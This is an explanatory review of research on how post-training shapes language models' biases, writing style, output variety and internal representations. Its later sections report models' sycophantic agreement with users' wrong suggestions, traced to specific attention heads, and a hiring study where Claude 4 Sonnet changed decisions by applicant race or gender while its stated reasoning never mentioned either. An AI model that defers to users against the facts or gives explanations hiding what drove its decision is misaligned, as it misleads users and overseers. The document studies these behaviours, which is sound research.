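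Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against any departure from standard English, such as informal or incorrect writing, could explain the dialect results. Single features of African American English, such as "finna" for the near future, were enough to evoke the stereotypes. These findings make the dialect results better evidence of racial bias than pairings of "black" with "grenade".

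The adjectives that models associate with Black people and with speakers of African American English are limited evidence of what post-training does. Hofmann and colleagues argue that human feedback teaches models to hide racism, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed entirely positive stereotypes when asked about Black people directly and entirely negative ones when responding to the dialect. But RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained without human feedback, had the same kind of gap. GPT-2 was just as negative about dialect speakers, so feedback can't have been the original source of the prejudice. The adjectives fit the view that post-training improves what models say openly and leaves their associations with dialect largely unchanged, but these models also differ in size, age and training data.

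### Seven tasks and newer models

Most of those models are now old. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven newer ones, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Grok 4.1. The researchers work at Enkrypt AI, an AI security company. They used about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of group, including caste, accent, health and political party.

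They ordered seven tasks from direct to indirect. The table gives the lowest and highest share of stereotyped answers among the seven models, leaving out refusals:

| Task | Type | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who gets a role or resource | Direct | 0.91–1.00 |
| Judging which of two sentences is more plausible | Direct | 0.16–0.82 |
| Writing a short comparison | In between | 0.32–0.98 |
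| Completing a sentence | Indirect | 0.57–0.99 |
| Filling in a blank | Indirect | 0.99–1.00 |
| Choosing what happens next | Indirect | 0.15–0.38 |
| Assigning two people to roles | Indirect | 0.07–0.98 |

Kumar and colleagues' results show that a model's apparent bias depends heavily on the task, and that two indirect tasks can disagree as much as a direct and an indirect one. Overall, the results don't support their conclusion that models resist stereotypes on direct tasks and reproduce them on indirect ones. In four of the seven models, the average bias score was higher on the direct tasks. Their main example, a gap of 0.43 for GPT-5.4-mini, also has the higher score on the direct task, with 1.00 when the model chose who gets a role and 0.57 when it completed sentences.

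The instructions may explain some of the highest scores. In the fill-in-the-blank task, the model is told to choose the most "contextually logical" group, and in the role task it is told to go by "common societal perceptions". A model that puts "Brahmin", a high caste in India, into a sentence about someone others considered pure and sacred may be reporting a stereotype because the instructions call for one. GPT-5.4-mini largely avoided stereotypes in the role task, with a score of 0.07, but not in the fill-in-the-blank task.

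The refusals are better evidence of how developers have trained these models. On the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused 13.6% of prompts that paired a racial group with something negative and 3.4% of those that paired one with something positive. For caste, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. The models seem to have learned to avoid insults more than flattering stereotypes, even though calling only one caste pure also ranks the others below it. This is an inference from what chat models refuse, since the study did not test any base models.

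Kumar and colleagues also suggest that developers neglect biases that few benchmarks measure. Caste bias, which has one benchmark, had an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for racial bias, which has seven. But gender bias, which has eight, scored 0.65, the same as bias about rich and poor countries, which has one.

Letting a model reason before it answers can reduce indirect bias, but the effect varies by model and by stereotype. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average drop of 0.189 on its bias score, with drops ranging from 0.001 for Llama to 0.408 for Claude. Reasoning clearly weakened the association of men with careers and women with families. It had no detectable effect on associations with "fat" and "thin", which often describe things other than people. This fits the race-blindness explanation, since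 a model can hardly correct for a stereotype if it doesn't connect the word with people.

Indirect bias can also be very small when the prompt contains the facts needed to answer. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) replaced the names of groups with characteristics associated with them and asked questions about short passages. When the passage gave enough information to answer, the average bias was only 0.03 toward the stereotype. Naming the groups produced a small bias in the opposite direction. Indirect bias is likely to matter more when a model has to guess or make a judgment.

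### Hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave chat models real CVs from people in information technology, varied the names to suggest different races and genders, and asked whether to interview each applicant. The prompts also told the models not to discriminate. In this simple version, the four open models treated Black and white applicants almost equally, with gaps of about 2 percentage points or less.

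The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, and every gap favored Black applicants over white ones or women over men.

When the prompt included a description of Meta's culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favored Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. The gaps stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks removed every phrase that might have led the models to favor diversity, such as the description's mention of people from all backgrounds.

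Removing names from CVs wouldn't fully remove racial bias. In another test, the researchers left out the names and added membership of a college's alumni group to the CVs. The open models favored applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can also signal other things, such as prestige, but an intervention that reduced the models' use of race shrank this gap too.

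The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason before deciding removed the racial gap in the test with Meta's description, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%.

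These results seem to contradict the dialect experiments, in which models gave Black speakers worse jobs. The models and tasks differ, but the way race is signalled may also matter. A chat model may compensate for discrimination when a CV includes a name or a historically Black college that signals race, but respond to dialect with the stereotype and not correct for it. Testing both cues on the same CVs would show whether this is right.

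The results also contrast with Kumar and colleagues' first task, in which models nearly always gave the role or resource to the more privileged group. That task makes the model choose between two people described by little more than their group. The hiring prompts present one applicant at a time, with a CV that provides other information. A score from a forced choice between groups is therefore a poor guide to how a model would screen real applicants.

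Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by changing the models' internal activity. They found the direction in that activity that best separated the two races or genders, then set the activity along it to the midpoint for every applicant. This hides race from the model, whereas Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making race more prominent. Both methods can work because the model hadn't treated "black" as a race in the word-matching task, but had apparently recognized and used the applicant's race in the hiring task.

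It isn't clear that post-training caused the preference for Black and female applicants. Training a model to avoid discrimination could plausibly make it overcorrect, but Karvonen and Marks report no comparison with base models. Most of the earlier hiring research they discuss also lacks this comparison. That research includes a large study with gaps of only 1 to 2 points and a benchmark on which models disadvantaged men. Researchers would need to run the same CVs through a base model and each later checkpoint to separate preferences already in the base model from those added by post-training.

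### Exaggerated Republicans and Democrats

A model can also stereotype political groups, whatever its own political opinions are. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to place the two main US parties on ten issues, such as health insurance and defense spending. For most issues, the scale ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more conservative positions. The researchers compared the answers with the positions Republicans and Democrats gave for themselves in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey.

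The models generally placed Republicans too far to the right and Democrats too far to the left. People make the same mistake, but the models' estimates were more exaggerated. Jeoung and colleagues suggest that models, like people, give too much weight to whatever distinguishes a group. This can distort estimates because a position can be much more common among Republicans than among Democrats even if most Republicans don't hold it.

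In a preliminary test, researchers compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B. The two gave the same placement in 40% of cases. In another 25%, the base model exaggerated the Republican position less than the chat model did, and in 5%, it exaggerated the Democratic position less. The researchers suggest that RLHF may make political stereotypes worse.

The published averages support this only weakly. The base model also placed Democrats further left than the chat model did on four of the ten issues, which the researchers' summary leaves out. Averaging the distance between the parties over all ten issues gives these results:

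| Source | Average distance between the parties |
|---|---|
| Party supporters' own positions | 1.07 |
| People's guesses | 1.52 |
| Llama 2 70B base | 1.64 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 2.14 |

Much of the difference between the two models comes from one question, about urban unrest, on which the base model placed Democrats to the right of Republicans. Without that question, the distance is 1.99 for the base model and 2.22 for the chat model, compared with 1.11 for party supporters. So the base model already exaggerated the divide, and post-training may have widened it a little.

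In Grief-Albert and colleagues' interviews with newer models, the chat models exaggerated the differences between groups and the base models understated them. This is better evidence that post-training adds to such exaggeration.

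## Text analysis: style, tone and variety

Text analysis examines how a model writes, while questionnaires and bias tests record which answer it picks. Researchers either count words and grammatical features in long samples or compare many answers to the same prompt. They can use the same counts for base models, chat models and people, as long as all of them write the same kind of text.

### Counting grammatical features

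Corpus linguists study language through large collections of text. In the 1980s, the corpus linguist Douglas Biber listed more than 60 features that distinguish kinds of writing, including pronouns, passives, hedges like "almost", and nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives). Software can now count these features.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, used this list to compare human writing with that of GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and chat versions of two sizes of Llama 3. They started with 12,000 English texts, from podcast transcripts and film scripts to academic papers. Each model received about 500 words of a text and wrote 500 more in the same style. The researchers compared this continuation with the author's own next 500 words, so topic and genre were roughly the same.

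The Llama base models used most features about as often as people did, and the chat models did not. These are some of the largest differences for GPT-4o:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "She left, closing the door behind her" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he lied is obvious" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
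| Phrases joined by "and" | "noise and pollution" | 1.9 times |
| Passive that names no agent | "The window was broken" | About half |

Most of these features pack a lot of information into nouns and phrases, which suits a report better than a conversation. The chat versions of Llama 3 showed the same general tendencies. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones of the same kind.

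A classifier using only the feature counts identified which of the seven sources wrote a text 66% of the time, versus 14% for guessing. Most of its errors were confusing the two sizes of the same model, and it mistook only 4.2% of the models' texts for human writing. In tests against one model at a time, a simpler classifier was right about 75% of the time for the base models and well over 90% for the chat models.

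Vocabulary changed too. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of its texts, 155 times as often. The chat versions of Llama overused "palpable" and "unease". The base models' most overused words look more like accidents. The smaller base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one document.

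### How far each model moves from the author's style

Judging a style from dozens of separate counts is hard, so Biber also grouped features that tend to occur together into dimensions. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns both indicate a narrative style. Another dimension runs from involved writing, such as a personal letter, to informational writing, such as an encyclopedia entry.

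Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, tested 16 models on six of these dimensions. Like Reinhart and colleagues, they had models continue human texts, in this case contemporary British ones. Because an author's own style also drifts within a text, they scaled each model's difference from the author by the variation between the two halves of the human texts.

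The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the authors' style. On average, it shifted about as much as the two halves of the originals differed from each other. An older base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, also came close. Most models made the texts more informational, more explicit about what they referred to, and less abstract. Biber counts passives as a sign of abstract style, so the drop in abstractness fits GPT-4o's avoidance of passives.

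The gap between base and chat models reflects failed outputs as well as style. Llama's chat version failed completely on some texts, and these failures count toward its distance from human writing. The advantage of base models has been shown only for English. When Milička and colleagues repeated the test in Czech, most base models couldn't produce usable text, and even the best chat model was about as far from human style as the worst models were in English.

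A model's style depends on its prompt as well as its training. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long instructions that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style under a short instruction to continue the text. Some of what readers recognize as a chatbot's style may therefore come from the role the prompt assigns, although the model presumably learned how to play that role in post-training.

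Chat models also bring this style to people's writing when they edit it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models that revised human-written essays removed 40% to 60% of the pronouns and used 57% to 90% more adjectives, whereas people who revised essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. When asked for minimal edits, the models still removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns. Removing pronouns probably also removes some of the writer's personal experience from the essay.

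Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. This could make it harder to tell who wrote a text. It may also remove some of the differences in style that researchers use to study people's social background, personality and mental health.

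### Does human feedback explain "delve"?

The best-known change in vocabulary is the sudden popularity of "delve" in scientific writing. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They kept only the 21 words that ChatGPT also overused when it wrote abstracts, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore".

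They found no sign that the words came from pretraining. ChatGPT used them far more often than Wikipedia, news text or scientific abstracts do, although OpenAI hasn't published ChatGPT's training data. A popular theory is that the words are common in the English of the countries where raters live, such as Nigeria. A collection of regional varieties of English didn't support this, but it has only about a million words for most varieties, which isn't much for studying rare words.

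This left human feedback as a plausible cause, but a first experiment with raters was inconclusive. Participants seemed to have become wary of the word "delve", which was already notorious as a sign of AI writing.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of almost 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and compared the continuations. The chat model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. Of the 814 words that the chat model used significantly more often than the base model, 813 were also more common in its continuations than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

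To see whether raters like these words, the researchers had the chat model write many versions of 30 abstracts. For each abstract, they picked two versions of similar length, one with many of the words and one with few. They recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After the researchers excluded careless answers, about half the ratings remained, and 52.4% of these favored the version with more of the words.

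A preference this small could have a large effect. It corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. With a KL penalty weight of about 0.04 (a β of 24 in the notation used here), training would multiply the odds of the favored version by about ten. Developers often use a much weaker penalty.

The preference itself is less certain. The researchers' main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20 of them. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but they used it to test whether the share was above 0%, when the relevant comparison is 50%. The regression gives a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 56%, so an even split is still possible. Raters chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word that had increased the most. Raters may have learned to distrust the word, as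 with "delve", but the result doesn't strengthen the case for human feedback.

Reinhart and colleagues attribute the change in vocabulary to instruction tuning, while Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause. Both groups compared base models with finished chat models from the Llama 3 family, so their comparisons can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of human feedback. If an earlier chatbot wrote some of the example answers used for SFT, SFT alone could have passed on the words that chatbot overused.

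A favorite word can appear during SFT and become less common during preference training, as "serendipity" did in Olmo 3.1 32B. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave each of the model's checkpoints the prompt "Pick a word" about 200 times. The base model never answered "serendipity". The SFT checkpoint did so 14% of the time, but the rate fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Language models supplied most of Olmo's preference judgments, so this result is only weak evidence about human raters.

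Punctuation habits can also weaken. Em dashes are another supposed sign of AI writing, and Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted four in 8,186 words by Llama 3.1 8B's base version and none in 9,241 words by its chat version. The sample was only ten essays from each model, and if both used em dashes at the same rate, all four would fall in the base model's text about 5% of the time. But GPT-4.1 used more than ten per 1,000 words in the same study, so whether later training strengthens or suppresses a habit may well depend on the company.

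### Repeating the other speaker's grammar

People tend to reuse each other's grammar without noticing. After hearing "I handed Anna the keys", a speaker is more likely to say "She lent Tom the car" than "She lent the car to Tom". If chat models did this more than people do, it could be a subtle form of agreeableness.

In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) tested eight matched pairs of Llama and Gemma models using 707 everyday English conversations in which other researchers had replaced one speaker's lines with model replies. Eberstadt broke each sentence into grammar rules, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and measured how many of the previous speaker's rules reappeared in the reply.

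The chat version reused more rules than the base version in all eight pairs. The increase was largest for Llama 3.2 1B, from 16.3% to 25.7%. However, the chat models' replies also shared more rules with random lines from other conversations. Their replies contained more grammatical structure, so they had more chances to match any text.

Among replies with the same number of rules, the result reversed, and the odds of reusing a rule were about 40% lower for the chat models. Eberstadt warns against treating this as a causal estimate, because the model determines how much structure its reply contains. Still, the chat models' higher overall reuse probably came from writing fuller replies rather than from a stronger tendency to copy grammar. The same problem can affect any count of a stylistic habit that doesn't account for the length or complexity of the text.

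Chat models' replies were also closer in meaning to the previous line than base models' were, again in all eight pairs. Eberstadt didn't compare these scores with random lines, so staying on topic could explain the difference.

### Variety of words and variety of meaning

So far, the comparisons have mostly concerned a model's typical text. Output variety is about how much its answers to one prompt differ from each other, and this can mean two things. Suppose someone asks three times for something to do on Saturday:

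- "Go for a hike in the hills", "Try walking a mountain trail" and "Why not trek up a nearby peak?" have high lexical variety because the wording changes, but low semantic variety because the suggestion is always the same.
- "Go for a hike", "Go for a swim" and "Go for a pizza" have low lexical variety and higher semantic variety.

Karouzos and colleagues measured lexical and semantic variety in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. For lexical variety, they counted distinct sequences of one to five words, adjusted for length. For semantic variety, they used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the distances between the 16 answers to each prompt.

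On creative writing, lexical variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Olmo 3 Think, while semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model's low lexical score may partly reflect repetition, since base models sometimes get stuck on a phrase, as Llama did with "Deborah".

The finished models' stories were less varied but also better. Another language model preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. For someone who wants one good story, this is a clear improvement. The loss of variety matters more when someone asks for ten ideas, or when thousands of people ask for the same thing.

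### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

The earlier comparison of Olmo 3 Think and Instruct covered only SFT and DPO. This table adds reinforcement learning and gives each change in semantic variety as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. The developers trained the experimental RL-Zero models from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
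|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Only two models, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the example answers for Think. The Instruct examples came from more sources, which probably explains why Instruct had more variety left after SFT, even though it started from Think's SFT checkpoint. That left more variety for DPO to remove, and the two versions finished at about the same level, so in this comparison the broader SFT data only delayed the loss.

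The reasoning that Think writes before each answer doesn't cause its loss of variety. When Karouzos and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, its accuracy fell on hard tasks, but the variety didn't return.

Reinforcement learning can preserve most of a model's variety, at least with the amount of training used for RL-Zero, although it has a reputation for making models repetitive and in theory can reduce them to a single answer. How much variety RL-Zero kept depended on the reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

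RL-Zero isn't a practical alternative to a chat model, though. It solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and its stories were no better than the base model's. It may have kept its variety partly because training changed it less. The same kind of training had a much larger effect on Instruct's answers to the mathematics problems, where it removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's.

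### Removing wrong answers also reduces variety

Some loss of variety is harmless. On the school mathematics problems, the base model got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right and Think got about 15 right. Answers can be wrong in many ways, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will produce less varied answers even if it knows just as many correct methods.

To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety a second time using only the correct answers. They could do this for the six tasks that have a checkable answer:

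| Task | Share of the lost variety also missing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Completing Python functions (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

Almost all the variety lost on HumanEval was mistakes, while most of the variety lost on format instructions was legitimate alternatives. These results don't carry over to political or moral questions, which have no answer key for separating the two.

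### Different companies, similar answers

If each chatbot is repetitive, variety depends on different chatbots giving different answers. According to Parikh, *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, tested models on 26,000 open-ended requests and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers. A later critique by Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper's measure counted 20% to 32% of genuinely different answers as similar, although some of the similarity remained under a stricter test.

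Parikh avoided this problem by asking for one-word answers, which either match or don't. The October 2026 version of the census gave 105 models each of 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. When a model didn't give the most common answer, it often gave the same alternative as other models. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

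People's answers are much more varied. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers American students gave in an older study. The most common answer accounted for 36% of the students' responses on average and 69% of the models'. Only 31% of the students said "oak". The tasks weren't identical, because the students had listed as many examples as they could. A broader group of people would probably have varied more.

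Countries were the exception. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, while the models named it in two of 820 answers and mostly spread their choices over countries such as Japan, France and Canada. People in a group can give similar answers because they share a situation that a model isn't in.

Parikh also tested checkpoints of open models to see when this convergence begins. The table shows how often each one gave the answer most common among the 105 models:

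| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

SFT causes the largest change in each case, but part of that change is just the models learning to answer the question. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities the models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the overall favorite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and SFT didn't raise this share. So SFT seems mainly to have brought out a shared preference from pretraining.

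Models don't have to converge this much. Two versions of DeepSeek V3 share a base model, but one gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while the other did so in only 7. Some of the most unusual answers in the census came from lightly post-trained models and from models that hobbyists had tuned for a distinctive character.

One-word answers are a narrow test, since naming a tree is very different from discussing immigration. The census also doesn't measure style. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes earlier research on news writing in which human writers differed more from each other than any of them did from the language models, as if the models wrote like an average of them all.

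### Fine-tuning can add variety or remove it

Most of these results concern training that made models narrower, but the survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues showed that SFT can make them more varied. The researchers also trained the same four chat models on programs people wrote to solve coding problems. Before this training, the two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. The training brought all four closer to the human level of variety.

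The variety of a model's answers depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. In the survey experiments, one of the Qwen models started out close to human variety. A small amount of fine-tuning made it much more repetitive, and matching answers became 2.22 times as common as in the US General Social Survey. More data corrected this. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, the typical rate of matching answers was within 10% of the human rate for all four models on all three surveys.

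This fits the Olmo results. Olmo 3 Think learned from examples written by two models and became narrow, while the models trained on survey answers from thousands of people became about as varied as people are. It is still an open question whether a developer could then run preference training without losing that variety.

### Fewer viewpoints and more uniform portraits

Variety matters most for contested questions and for descriptions of people. One of the 15 Olmo tasks used PRISM, a collection of prompts that people in many countries wrote for chatbots, often about values and controversial subjects. The Think model lost 78% of the base model's semantic variety on these prompts, more than its average loss of 62%.

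That figure doesn't mean that 78% of the viewpoints disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues also used a model that detects contradictions between statements. On PRISM, Think's answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. Think may have kept several positions and expressed them in similar terms, or it may just have been inconsistent. Instruct's answers contradicted each other less, so it seems to have lost variety in both expression and position. Neither measure can identify whose views are missing.

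Lost variety also affects how models portray groups. Researchers sometimes have a model answer survey questions as, for example, a woman over 60 from a rural area. Real women who fit that description disagree with one another, so a model that gives nearly the same answer every time makes them seem more alike than they are. Angelina Wang and colleagues warned in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 that language models used in place of human participants can misportray identity groups and flatten them in this way.

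Skobelev and colleagues' survey experiments measured this effect, because each prompt told the model which demographic group to imitate. If a group is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, two random members agree half the time. For a model that answers "yes" 90% of the time when imitating that group, two answers would match 82% of the time, or 1.64 times as often.

Before fine-tuning, three of the four chat models typically showed only one-third to two-thirds as much variety as the people they were imitating. The gap was largest on the World Values Survey, the only one of the three surveys that covers more than one country. The fourth model was close to the human level. The study didn't test the matching base models, so it can't show how much of the gap came from post-training.

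Flattening makes the exaggerated differences that Grief-Albert and colleagues found in chat models more serious. If a model places Democrats and Republicans too far apart and also makes the members of each party too similar, the parties' views barely overlap. Each answer could still describe a view that many members hold, so a test that grades one answer at a time would miss the stereotype, which lies in the whole set of answers.

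## Measurements inside the network

When a chat model gives balanced answers, post-training may have removed the base model's partisan tendencies or only stopped them from showing. The answers could look the same either way, so some researchers study the numbers the network computes while producing an answer.

### Probes, directions, features and heads

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers.

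A *direction* is a list of fixed weights, one for each number in an activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a single score. A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns such weights from labeled examples, such as tweets marked Republican or Democratic. In *steering*, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. If the text changes as expected, the direction can influence what the model writes.

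A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and expresses each activation as a combination of a few of them. Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. An *attention head* is part of a layer that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads.

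### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on the activations of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Probes on the first few layers barely separated the parties. At layer 18, the probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time.

When asked directly for the author's party, the model was right only 64.4% of the time. Tam takes this gap as a sign that the model encodes more about partisanship than its answers show. Some of the gap may arise because the probe was trained on labeled tweets, while the model had to answer without labeled examples. The probe could also have learned the habits of individual politicians if their tweets were in both its training and test data.

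For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and chat versions and scored their layer-18 activations along the same direction. Here is how the two versions continued two of the sentences:

| Prompt | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| "The Heritage Foundation promotes" | "the principles of free enterprise, limited government, individual freedom" and other conservative values | Introduces the foundation as "a conservative think tank", then lists its positions |
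| "The ACLU fights for" | "the rights of all people, including those who are incarcerated", then continues as "we" | Gives the organization's full name, then lists its key issues |

These two prompts had the base model's highest and lowest scores, 1.25 and −0.50. The chat model's scores ran from −0.01 to 0.39, a range less than a quarter as wide. The Heritage prompt was an outlier, but without it the standard deviation of the base model's scores would still be nearly three times the chat model's.

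The base model continued both sentences in the voice of the organization, as a page on its website might.

Almost all the chat model's scores were on the Republican side of zero, although its text was neutral. Tam traced most of this offset to a constant that the sparse autoencoder had learned from the tweets. Much of the rest came from a feature for formal text with numbered points. The tweets that activated this feature most were more often from Republicans. So a score on a "partisan" direction can partly measure style.

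### Did training cut the connection?

Tam also read the tweets that most strongly activated the highest-ranked features and picked out five with recognizable political content. All five were inactive in the chat model on all 84 prompts but active in the base model on some of them.

Steering with single features affected the base and chat models differently. One prompt began "DEI programs in the federal government are" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). When a feature for attacks on Joe Biden was added, the base model called the programs "a joke", while the chat model described their aims. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but stopped it from affecting the text.

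Tam's other experiments changed the same chat model's stance by steering it with the full partisan direction, so "severed" is too strong. When steered left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be a fairer way to provide healthcare. When steered right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed those words to a Republican congressman, though Tam found no source for the quotation.

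The single-feature pushes were also much weaker along the partisan direction. At the highest strength, the anti-Biden feature changed the partisan score by 1.46, compared with 12 for the full direction. Each push changed the score equally in both versions. This follows from arithmetic, since adding the same numbers to any activation changes its score by the same amount, but Tam treats it as a sign that both versions' representations still respond.

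The chat model's neutrality may also depend on the prompt looking like a message from a user. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the model continued the sentences directly, as a base model would. Even with the partisan direction removed, it wrote that Medicare for All would "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". In *The Neutral Mask*, it instead began a new answer with a neutral description.

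### Which conclusions the limits weaken

The most serious limit is that Tam trained the probe on the chat version and applied it to the base version. Tam therefore warns against reading the base model's scores as Republican or Democratic. This weakens the claim that post-training compressed a partisan signal, since the base model's scores may have spread out for reasons unrelated to party. If every chat prompt ended with the same formatting tokens, that alone could have made the chat model's scores more similar.

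The claim that political features are absent from the chat model is weaker because it rests on five features chosen by hand from a dictionary of 32,768, and their labels are imprecise. One feature that Tam associates with social justice was also active in the base model on prompts about a healthy breakfast and buying a car.

Tam studied only one small model, so the results may not apply to other models or training recipes. But these limits don't affect the findings that the chat model wrote more balanced text on these prompts and that its activations still separate the two parties' tweets.

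### The heads that carry a user's opinion

The evidence on sycophancy is better because it comes from comparing the same components before and after post-training. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice science questions that a chat model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user suggested a wrong answer.

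They then used activation patching, as Sun and colleagues did to study race and color. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from the run without the suggestion. An effect of 0 means the replacement left the model's preference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion reached the last token of the prompt around layer 12, several layers before the model settled on an answer. A few early attention heads carried it there, and replacing the outputs of the top four reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

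Eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. Only four were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?", and some of the others seemed to suppress the original answer. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection are different behaviors.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the base version of Llama:

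| Heads | Shared among the ten strongest | Average effect, base | Average effect, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early heads, which carry the opinion | 7 of 10 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Late heads, which retrieve the answer | 9 of 10 | 0.117 | 0.118 |

Post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism already in the base model, while leaving answer retrieval almost unchanged. The doubling in the early-head averages is probably an overestimate, because they cover the ten heads that were strongest in the chat model, and choosing them that way favors heads that gained the most. Across all the early heads, effects were about a third larger in the chat model than in the base model.

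For this comparison, the researchers also had to replace the user's opinion in the prompts with the statement "The answer is (B)". Both versions then had to complete "The answer is (". A model can do this by repeating the earlier phrase, so some of the overlap between the two versions may come from copying rather than deference.

### Why another study credits post-training

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that post-training largely creates this susceptibility. It compared a chat model's activations on prompts where the model gave in to a misleading cue with those on prompts where it didn't, and used the difference as a direction. In four of the five base models, the corresponding direction was almost unrelated to the chat model's, with a cosine similarity of 0.04 to 0.10, where 1 means identical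 and 0 means unrelated.

The paper also tracked OLMo 2 across its training checkpoints. The share of known answers that the model gave up because of a cue rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. By then, the direction already had a similarity of 0.83 to the final direction.

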